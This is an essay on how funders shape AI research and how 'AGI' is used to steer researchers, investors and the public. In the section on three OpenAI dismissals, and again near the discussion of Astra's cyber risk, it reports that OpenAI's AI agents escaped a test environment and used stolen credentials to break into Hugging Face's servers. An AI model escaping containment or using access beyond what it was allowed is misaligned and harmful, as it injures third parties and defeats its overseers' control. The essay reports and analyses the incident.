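These figures are evidence of companies' presence in AI research, but they don't show whether funding changed what was studied. On that question, the last column of the table suggests that papers drew on much the same fields whoever paid for them. Company-funded papers leaned slightly towards linguistics and publicly funded ones towards theory. Company-funded papers cited one another more than average, but only by about two percentage points, and the difference was larger for the other two groups.

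The data stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and they leave out NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, because the database didn't cover it. Acknowledgements are also quite incomplete, because authors forget to name sponsors and researchers who receive free computing time may not think of it as funding. The fall after 2020 may only mean that companies had begun publishing on their own websites.

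Studies of authors' employers give higher figures. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. That is more than three times the share that acknowledged company funding in 2020. The two results are compatible because Google employees, for example, list Google as their employer and usually have no grant to acknowledge.

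Abdalla and Abdalla, whose comparison with tobacco companies came up earlier, found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals had at least one author with a financial tie of any kind to a large technology company. Percentages like this sound more alarming than they should, because one such author is enough to count the whole paper.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), a study of a neighbouring field, found industry links in half of the papers but only 21% of the authors. If a fifth of authors have ties and every paper has three authors, about half the papers will include such an author by chance. The uneven spread of company support is more telling. The top 10% of authors received 79% of it, measured in years of funding and collaboration. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but so would a preference among companies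 for working with the best-known people.

### Computers, staff and unpublished work

Companies may influence research more through what they own than through grants. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of new AI doctorates in the United States going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to about 70% by 2020.

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online publication Transformer, gives more recent figures. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 of the specialised chips called GPUs, whereas less than a decade earlier a few had been enough. A doctoral student in computer science earns about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers think they have to join a company to work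 on the best models, though some company employees report having little more access than academics.

This has almost certainly changed what universities study, because researchers can't run experiments on a model they can't train or open up. But the change came from cost and limited access, and companies would have caused it even if they had no views about academic research.

Companies also decide what their own staff publish. OpenAI and DeepMind became stricter about this around 2022, as they began to turn their research into products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most of their comments were about how the work would look, and researchers who expected a refusal wondered why they should start a project at all. In another account, a former OpenAI researcher said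 the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides.

This is better evidence of changed direction than any count of papers, because it describes people dropping projects because of a sponsor's interests. But it is thin, since it comes from anonymous former staff of one company. There is at least one well-known case elsewhere. In 2020 Google asked Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or take her name off it, and she left the company in the dispute that followed. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) calls this an attempt to censor research critical of Google's business. Google said Gebru's paper had ignored relevant research.

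### What the US military asks for

Lucy Suchman, who helped write the case against DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative in the 1980s, has returned to the subject with two younger researchers. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), Widder, Gururaja and Suchman collected 7,187 documents from the US Department of Defense's calls for grant proposals between 2007 and 2023. They used software to search and sort the documents, then read a selection closely.

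Widder and colleagues were especially interested in "basic research", which is supposed to seek knowledge with no particular product in mind. Many academics see it as a morally safer way to take military money. Yet the 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship offers support for "blue sky" work but requires it to relate to long-term national security needs. An Army call for research at historically Black colleges suggests that laser sensing could be used "in support of field artillery targeting". Widder and colleagues argue that the "basic research" label lets researchers avoid thinking about such uses while they learn to describe their work in the military's terms.

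The Department of Defense provides a large share of research funding at some universities, including 42% at Carnegie Mellon. But its calls for proposals only show what the department wanted. Widder and colleagues didn't trace which proposals were funded or what the recipients went on to study. A professor may add a sentence about warfighters to a proposal and then do the research she had already planned.

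Some of their evidence even suggests that the military followed academics, since new techniques appeared in the calls shortly after they became popular in universities. In 2017 and 2018, when deep learning already dominated much of AI, the calls criticized its "crippling fragility", and several ruled out funding for it. They described it as inevitable only from about 2020. So the Pentagon is very unlikely to have caused deep learning's rise, although it may have influenced how researchers developed it afterwards.

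Other evidence, however, suggests that funding has changed what gets studied. In 2016 the neuroscience part of the Vannevar Bush programme offered funding for research on links between brains and computers that would help people recover from brain injuries. In later calls, the purpose of such links was to connect soldiers with AI systems. Widder and colleagues also cite earlier research on language technology, which found that the field's culture changed when the Department of Defense moved from patient, open-ended funding to funding based on benchmarks. The benchmarks were a proxy for progress, and choosing them changed the field's direction, much as the choice of a proxy did in heart medicine.

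Anyone can read the funding calls, so any manipulation here depends on researchers not considering an interest that the sponsor has published. Sireesh Gururaja discloses that military funding partly supports his research, though not this project, so taking such funding doesn't stop every critic from speaking out.

### From computer vision to surveillance

Patents can link research to products that armed forces, police and shops might buy. *Big Brother IS watching you!*, a press release on the science news site Scimex, summarises a 2025 study in *Nature* by Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues. They analysed more than 19,000 papers published between 1990 and 2020 from a leading computer vision conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. Five times as many papers fed into surveillance-related patents in the 2010s as in the 1990s. In a random sample of 100 papers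 and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people.

The team also noticed that papers often call people "objects", which makes the possible uses of the research harder to see. According to Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon topped the list of institutions whose research led to surveillance patents. Birhane concluded that surveillance in the field is "pervasive and normalised", contrary to the usual belief that only a small part of the field is harmful.

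An earlier study by CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, classed only about 5% to 8% of computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019 as relevant to visual surveillance, with little change over time. Its figure is very different because it counted papers on particular tasks, such as recognising faces or following a person from one camera to the next, while Kalluri and colleagues counted any use of data about human bodies, behaviour or spaces. A program that helps a car avoid pedestrians extracts data about people, but few would call it surveillance. CSET's definition, however, would miss a general method for detecting objects, which may do more for surveillance than a minor paper on faces.

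The fivefold rise is in the number of papers, and the conference grew enormously in those decades, so the rise alone can't show that researchers turned towards surveillance. The papers also came before the patents, so the patents didn't fund them. The study is good evidence about who can use the results, the last of the four levels of purpose, but it doesn't establish that police or security agencies chose the research topics.

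### How donors built AI safety

Here, AI safety means research on preventing advanced AI from causing disasters, including human extinction. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe how a community formed around this research. Many members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. They recruited and advised students, debated on web forums, made forecasts about AI, wrote research papers and ran prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues think these activities reinforced one another, so moral convictions and claims to knowledge became hard to separate.

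The money came from a few sources. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, paid for many grants through the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed within the year when his exchange went bankrupt. The largest funder named in Transformer's article is Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, which has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. One of the article's criticisms is that grantmakers, company staff and supposedly independent evaluators are too close, often sharing offices, friends and partners.

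Donors' funding of AI safety research is probably the clearest case in AI of money changing what gets studied. Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe", and US government agencies are still reluctant to fund it. Donors therefore supported people whom few others would have paid. The field later grew partly because of this support, but also because companies hired safety staff and AI's rapid progress made concerns about safety seem less strange.

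Donors may also have influenced which kinds of safety research grew. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributes the field's popularity to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in this field try to work out what computations go on inside a model. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that some academics who study language technology had taken it up too, because students wanted advisers and funders wanted researchers to fund. Grantmakers didn't have to change these academics' views, and the topic may still have been a good one.

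Some people in the field say its distance from universities lets them work faster. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems, told Transformer that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere, so even a fast conference is too slow. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said that researchers save time by working with people they already know instead of vetting strangers. These are reasons for a closed community, but they don't address the worry that its members share the same blind spots.

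Funders' better reply is that they have paid people to disagree with them. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft reports 135 entries and says the organisation still wanted challenges to the worldview behind its grants. The Future Fund had earlier offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for a similar purpose, though Beckstead later warned in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that they would probably go unpaid.

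Ahmed and colleagues list prize competitions among the ways the community sustains itself, so the two sides are partly describing the same events. Entrants to a contest about how soon AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be can argue for different estimates, but the format is less inviting to someone who thinks the money belongs in labour rights or medical research. Still, Open Philanthropy has funded people well outside its own circle, including Kalluri, who led the study of surveillance patents and held one of its fellowships.

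### Company-funded ethics

Rodrigo Ochigame spent 14 months as a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab. In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019), he described how technology companies had shaped research on AI ethics and argued that they had promoted the subject to avoid legal restrictions. Critics call this ethics washing, meaning talk of ethics that makes a company look responsible, or keeps regulators away, without changing what the company does.

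Ochigame distinguished between no regulation, rules that require technical adjustments, and bans on some uses. Companies can accept adjustments, and large ones may even welcome them because they can afford the staff to make them. His example was facial recognition, which San Francisco and three other cities had barred in 2019, while Microsoft lobbied for milder laws that would require tests for bias. A researcher who tries to make facial recognition equally accurate for everyone is working on how it should function and has set aside whether the police should have it.

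Ochigame's most detailed evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. In 2018 the partnership drafted a statement on a California bill that expanded the use of software to decide who stays in jail before trial. Ochigame and his colleagues had concluded from their research that courts should not use such software, but the draft treated bias as a technical problem that better data could solve. Joichi Ito, the laboratory's director, complained privately that the partnership would "water down stuff we try to say". Ochigame also reports a meeting at which Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, then the partnership's co-chair and now head of Microsoft AI, discussed how promoting AI ethics had become "whitewashing". Neither man responded to Ochigame's requests for comment.

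The partnership described itself as a resource for policymakers and denied being a lobbying organisation. Its final statement did add that many experts thought nobody should be detained based on a score alone. Ochigame also concedes that none of the partnership's large companies sold software for pretrial decisions, and that most of the money in the $27 million ethics fund Ito helped run came from two technology investors, Reid Hoffman and Pierre Omidyar, not directly from companies. Omidyar also funds The Intercept.

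One of Ochigame's examples resembles industrial selection. Cynthia Dwork, who led an influential 2012 paper on fairness in algorithms, told him she had long worried about discriminatory advertising. Managers at Microsoft, where she worked, encouraged the research because the company was developing a new advertising system and wanted to avoid trouble with regulators. Ochigame believes her intentions were honest. If his account is right, the company affected how much of this research was done without changing her views.

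Sometimes a sponsor helps set the terms of a study. Young and colleagues examined a 2021 paper on an audit of software from Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants. Pymetrics paid the university researchers and agreed with them on the audit criteria. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including the company's chief executive. In return, the researchers got access to source code that outsiders normally can't see. An audit on these terms can be accurate about what it tests, but it can't establish whether the company should be sorting applicants this way.

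Research paid for by companies does not always produce results that suit them. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, showed that commercial face-analysis software, including Microsoft's, made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Campaigners used their results to argue for bans. People can therefore use research on bias to argue for either fixing a technology or banning it.

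Philosophers have also objected to how people use the charge of ethics washing. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that companies misuse ethics but argues that some critics make a related mistake when they dismiss ethics as mere performance. She sees moral philosophy as a way to work out which policies are justified, including whether companies should regulate themselves. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, worries that criticizing AI can hide our own responsibility for the values these systems embody. Both points are sound, but neither answers Ochigame's complaint about who paid for the inquiry and which conclusions got the most support.

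### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had covered the dismissals a week earlier. The background was an incident OpenAI revealed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

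OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material he shared. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

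Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and which rule it broke. Both could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. OpenAI had invited METR in, which is some evidence that it didn't want to hide the incident, but it may still have wanted to control what its staff told METR.

The dismissals could change what researchers study even if OpenAI's account is correct. Colleagues who aren't sure what was forbidden may avoid even permitted work, such as projects that need outside help. The three researchers said they feared this. Any such effect would show up in what OpenAI's safety staff publish over the next year or two, and in how freely outside evaluators can talk to them.

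### Other explanations

Funders may follow research that already works. This fits deep learning well, since its breakthrough came in 2012, company funding at conferences rose most steeply after 2016, and the Pentagon's funding calls came later still. It also helps explain the citations. Meta's paper on PyTorch, a free tool for building machine-learning systems, is cited often because so many people use the tool. The explanation fits AI safety less well, because donors paid for it before most academics thought there was anything to study. It also doesn't explain reviewers who object to a paper because it would look bad.

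Researchers may also choose companies for their computers, data and salaries. Gnewuch and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a quarter of AI researchers at five top institutions moved to industry. Nobody forced them, and many probably study what they always wanted to, but companies may still influence what gets studied. A researcher who joins a company for its computers can use them only on projects the company allows, and students who stay at universities may pick topics that will get them hired.

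Funders and academics may instead have shared the same aims from the start. Widder and colleagues themselves describe a "mutual enlistment", in which the military takes up academic ideas and academics take up military problems. Shared aims would also explain why company-funded and publicly funded papers cover similar topics. Gnewuch and colleagues treat this similarity as a sign of company influence, but the topics would be similar whether companies had influenced everybody or nobody.

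### What a study would need to show

These explanations make different predictions about timing. If money follows success, a topic should grow before the money arrives. If researchers move for the resources, their topics should change when they join a company and perhaps change back when they leave. If everyone shared the same aims, a grant should let people do more work without changing its subject. A study therefore needs data on what researchers were working on before they had the money, and on what similar researchers did without it.

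Suppose two groups of laboratories each devote 20% of their papers to automating office work. One group wins company grants and the other narrowly misses them. Three years later, the share is 50% in the funded group and 35% in the unfunded group. The funded group's share rose by 30 percentage points, but the unfunded group's rose by 15 without the money, so the best estimate of the grants' effect is the difference, 15 points. This could be too low, because the unfunded laboratories may have changed topic in the hope of winning next time.

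The comparison only works if something close to chance decided who got the money. Recent events offer some opportunities.

| Event | Whom to compare | What would suggest influence |
|---|---|---|
| The FTX Future Fund's collapse in 2022 | Researchers who lost its grants, and similar ones with other funders | Those who lost grants leave AI safety more often |
| A defence fellowship with a clear cut-off | Winners, and applicants who only just missed | Winners move towards the military uses named in the call |
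| Stricter publication rules at AI companies from about 2022 | Company staff, and university researchers on the same subjects | Papers on AI's harms become rarer among company staff only |

Researchers would also have to look beyond acknowledgements, as the study of social media research did, and trace past jobs, collaborations and free computing time. To study company research, they would need lists, held only by the companies, of projects that staff proposed and then dropped or could not publish. Following individuals would also miss industrial selection, so the study would have to count whose students got jobs.

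## Can a shared vision such as AGI be used to steer researchers and the public?

A grant steers the laboratory that receives it, but a shared vision can also steer people who never apply for a grant, because it affects which projects they think are worth doing and which laws they think are sensible. The leading vision in AI is AGI. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper from one of the main machine-learning conferences, sixteen researchers argue that the field should give up AGI as its single north-star goal. Two of them work at Google, which is trying to build AGI.

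### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good goals. They think all six occur elsewhere in AI research, and that talk of AGI makes them worse.

People who use the same word can seem to share a goal when they don't, which is called the *illusion of consensus*. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AGI might have arrived. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser collected some views on what that could mean. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI came years ago with large language models, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early champion of the term, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less than the whole internet, so today's models don't qualify. Both men could sign a statement in favour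 of AGI and still disagree about what to fund.

Talk of AGI can also *supercharge bad science*, because researchers test ideas they haven't defined. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention a paper that treated a model's ability to link objects in a picture with their visual context as evidence of "imagination". No result can count against such a claim unless someone says what imagination requires.

*Presuming value-neutrality* means treating a goal as purely technical when it contains a choice about what matters. The example is "universal intelligence", a measure that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, published with Marcus Hutter in 2007:

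intelligence = the sum, over all environments a computer could simulate, of 2^(−K) × V

Here V is the reward an agent can expect to earn in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe gets 1/1,024 of the weight. A hospital ward takes vastly more bits to describe than noughts and crosses, so skill at nursing adds almost nothing to the score. This weighting is harmless in a mathematical definition, but anyone who adopted the measure as the goal of AI would have decided, without discussing it, that nursing hardly matters.

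A *goal lottery* happens when luck or incentives determine which goal wins. François Chollet and his colleagues hoped his ARC puzzles, which are easy for people and were hard for AI, would encourage more varied research. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think ARC became another benchmark on which teams chase the top score, with extra media attention.

*Generality debt* builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The name comes from "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that cause more work later. OpenAI demonstrated Astra by having it format a legal contract, and says it can also lay out a circuit board and fill in a draft tax return. A lawyer, an engineer and a tax adviser would each look for different mistakes, and a developer who promises only a general system leaves all that testing to somebody else.

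Finally, *normalized exclusion* means leaving communities and other disciplines out of the choice of goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015. That mistake shows the harm exclusion can do, but it happened before AGI was a common topic, so it isn't evidence that the focus on AGI made exclusion worse. Their better example is that journalists often repeat claims that AI will replace experts in some profession without asking those experts.

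The paper as a whole has the same gap. It gives good reasons to think the traps exist, but little evidence that AGI makes them worse. Researchers could test whether it does by comparing papers that invoke AGI with similar papers that don't, and counting the undefined terms and untestable claims in each.

The advice to prefer many specific goals also seems less obviously right than it did in 2025. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Astra helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers and set records on tests in biology, chemistry, medicine and physics. Developers who had spread their computing power over separate projects in each subject might have reached these results later. But even with a system that can serve many ends, people still have to decide which to serve first.

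### How OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI

The vagueness of "AGI" became a practical problem once money depended on the term. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it only "pre-AGI" technology. If AGI arrived, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to later technology. Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points out that the term is hard to apply because the economic value of many jobs is difficult to define and laws may keep a capable system from doing them.

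The programmer Simon Willison traced the clause's wording over the years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). The table combines that history with the terms the companies published (Microsoft, 2025; Microsoft, 2026).

| Agreement | How the companies would know that AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A highly autonomous system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
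| 2023, as reported in December 2024 | OpenAI's systems can generate the maximum profits due to early investors, about $100 billion | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, and Microsoft's exclusive rights, but not its access to models, which lasts until 2032 |
| April 2026 | The published terms don't mention AGI | Nothing |

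The definition from 2019 matches OpenAI's public charter almost word for word. The contract's definition became public only when the contract appeared as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. The $100 billion condition comes from documents OpenAI gave to investors, which the news site The Information obtained. The Decoder describes it as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have had to both outperform people and earn enough. A machine that could do most people's jobs would therefore not have counted as AGI until it made enough money, and OpenAI didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

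The public therefore had one definition while investors had another that was much better for Microsoft. This is good evidence that a vague goal lets the parties with the money decide what it means. It is weaker evidence about research, because two companies signing a contract need a condition they can both check, and profit is easier to check than "most economically valuable work". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write that the economic definition helps guide OpenAI's engineering decisions, but they don't show that any engineer worked towards $100 billion.

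The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft seems to have ended on 27 April 2026. Under the new terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that reaching AGI would no longer trigger any change in the agreement.

Four months later, Brockman ended a press briefing on Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide. According to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

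The timing fits that reading. Announcing AGI could no longer start a dispute with Microsoft, and OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing that might value it at $850 billion. But Astra was a new and more capable model, so Brockman might have made the same remark without any commercial reason. Three days later, Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026) left out his hedges and described OpenAI itself as announcing that Astra had crossed the threshold.

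### Four claims that help the people who make them

Most people hear predictions about AGI but never see a contract about it. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender argue that such predictions help executives collect private and public money while avoiding accountability. They advise readers to ask which social problems a speaker is "papering over". That question is useful, but answering it can't show whether the speaker is wrong, because a claim that serves its speaker may also be sincere or true.

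The claim that AGI is inevitable is one example. On 21 January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, stood beside President Trump to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI. "AGI is coming very, very soon," he said, and superintelligence would follow. SoftBank was one of the project's main backers and needed lenders, suppliers and officials to believe him. Son probably believed it too, since he had been predicting superhuman machines for years and was committing tens of billions of dollars. "Very soon" also doesn't look foolish, given what Brockman said twenty months later.

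But Son was also helping to raise the money that would make his prediction come true. In private, OpenAI was less certain about the business side. In 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese news report on a podcast interview, Altman recalled that in early 2025 the company worried that its revenue would not keep up with its purchases of computing power. It started consumer and media businesses partly to have another use for the chips. These doubts were about revenue rather than AGI, but they show that people inside the company were planning for more than one future while the public heard about only one. This matters because researchers who think AGI is inevitable are also more likely to want it fast.

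OpenAI used the race with China to argue for lighter rules. In March 2025 it sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan, including relief from state AI laws and protection for training models on copyrighted material. If Chinese developers could use such data freely and American ones could not, it warned, "the race for AI is effectively over". OpenAI would have gained from both changes even if China had no AI industry. Still, the competition was real. That January, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests.

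The warning remains untested, because American companies kept training their models while the courts considered the copyright question. And even if a country needs to stay ahead, it doesn't follow that authors should bear the cost, since the companies or the government could pay them.

Promises of abundance help to justify spending. Altman looks forward to "widespread flourishing at a level that is currently difficult to imagine" in the April 2026 principles that defend OpenAI's purchases of computing power, though he adds that this outcome "is not guaranteed". The investor Marc Andreessen went further in January 2025, writing that AI would "crash wages" and bring a "consumer cornucopia" of nearly free goods. Later that year, his firm and Brockman were among the first funders of a political group with more than $100 million that opposes strict state rules on AI.

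Andreessen may well be right that AI will make many goods cheaper, but people will be better off only if prices fall further than their incomes. If prices fall by 90% and someone's wage falls by 95%, they can buy half as much as before. Anyone who promises abundance therefore needs to explain how people without shares in AI companies would get some of it, and Andreessen's phrase leaves this out.

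Warnings of catastrophe can raise money too. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence, and that December the institute asked donors for $6 million. The institute gains if people believe the warning. But Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 to build superintelligence and gave up that plan when he decided it was too dangerous, which is fairly strong evidence that he is sincere.

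Yudkowsky's warnings about AGI have also drawn people into developing it, which he now wants to stop. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had helped DeepMind find funding. A warning that a technology could end the world also implies that it is the most important thing a researcher could work on.

AI companies also issue warnings about their own products. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, meaning it might be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. Customers could read this as an advertisement, but OpenAI delayed the release to add safety tests and restricted the model's strongest cyber abilities to a small group, which probably cost it some sales. It also had good reason to worry, because its models had broken into Hugging Face's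 servers in July. Kagi News reports that experts consulted by Reuters said such incidents did not show machines developing a will of their own. One of them, Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, was more worried that AI systems would pursue assigned goals in ways nobody expected.

This kind of persuasion doesn't always work. Hanna and Bender write that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the House had passed as part of a funding bill in 2025. A month after their article appeared, the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

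### The TESCREAL thesis

In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru, who left Google in the dispute over her paper on language models, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the goal of building AGI to a family of movements they call TESCREAL. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to improve human beings through technology, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who might live in the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and a hope of utopia through technology, and that they inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics.

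They also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it. If a company advertises a system as able to act in any environment, there are no standard conditions to test it under. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues borrow this point for their account of generality debt.

Parts of the history are well documented. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Ben Goertzel, who helped make "AGI" a common term, wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*. He told Musser that during the lean years of the 1990s, people thought you were "a nutcase" if you even talked about building thinking machines. Small groups of enthusiasts kept pursuing the goal when it brought neither money nor respect. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first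 investors, through a conference on the technological singularity.

Critics object mainly to treating the movements as one. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh argued in 2023 that the label works like a conspiracy theory and leaves out the left-wing history of transhumanism. In 2024, Ozy Brennan argued in *Asterisk*, a magazine with roots in effective altruism, that the label hides large disagreements between the groups. These critics have their own loyalties, as Gebru and Torres do, but the disagreements are easy to verify. Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist movement, wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, while others under the same label want superintelligence as soon as possible.

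The thesis explains the early years of AGI better than the present. Microsoft could see a use for software that does most kinds of office work without adopting a utopian philosophy. The ambition is also as old as the Dartmouth proposal, which came long before extropians or effective altruists existed. And where an idea came from can't settle whether it is a good one. Learning that an early advocate of AGI was a cosmist is a reason to look closely at the advocate's assumptions, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

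### What the forecasts of 2026 change

In June 2025 Hanna and Bender wrote that AGI "certainly does not refer to any particular imminent technology". They described chatbots as programs good at one thing, predicting words from other words. Agüera y Arcas gives the best reply. He agrees that language models learn to predict the next word, but argues that doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world, so people can give a model an open-ended range of tasks.

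Forecasts have moved a long way in his direction. In a 2023 survey of thousands of published AI researchers, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reported that all its forecasters thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. In November, according to the news site Digg, Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028.

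Hassabis and Legg work for a company that benefits if investors believe them. The AI Futures Project sells no AI, but it became known for a scenario about the dangers of rapid progress, so it has a cause to promote. All three may still be right. What AI can already do gives their forecasts some support and considerably weakens the case that AGI is mere hype.

The forecasters mean different things by AGI, though. Legg's "minimal AGI" can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing whether one that knew only the science of 1911 could work out general relativity. The AI Futures Project looks at whether AI outperforms top experts. Brockman thinks AGI is already here, while Goertzel, who has been using Astra, finds that it only does faster what he could do himself. A newspaper that puts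 these people in one story about "AGI by 2028" creates the illusion of consensus that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe.

Their concern about who defines the goal, and Hanna and Bender's concern about who benefits from it, never depended on AGI being far away. The 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft did assign an outside panel to check any announcement of AGI. The panel would have protected the two companies rather than the public, and the published 2026 terms don't include it. So Brockman could welcome everyone to the AGI era with no independent body to confirm or reject his opinion.

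### Would a better definition be enough?

Some researchers would rather define AGI more precisely than abandon it as a goal. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI, similar to those used for self-driving cars. They rate a system separately on how many kinds of task it can do and how well it does them. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The researchers classed the version of ChatGPT available then as "emerging", the lowest level of AGI.

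With such a scale, people could ask Brockman which level he meant and on which tasks. Agüera y Arcas and Bach might find that they agree about what today's models can do and disagree only about where to apply the word. A clear common goal has helped other sciences. Biologists in the Human Genome Project knew what they were trying to sequence, so they could divide the work among laboratories in several countries and tell how much remained.

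Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that the levels reduce the illusion of consensus and may bring hidden values into the open. They still reject AGI as a goal, partly because the word has acquired a cultural meaning that no technical definition can remove, so "interested parties" can attach a utopia or a disaster to it and ask for more power. The history of the AGI clause supports them, because OpenAI's published definition from 2018 didn't stop the companies from agreeing on another. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, but that is even vaguer than AGI and already appears in the mission statements of companies they criticise.

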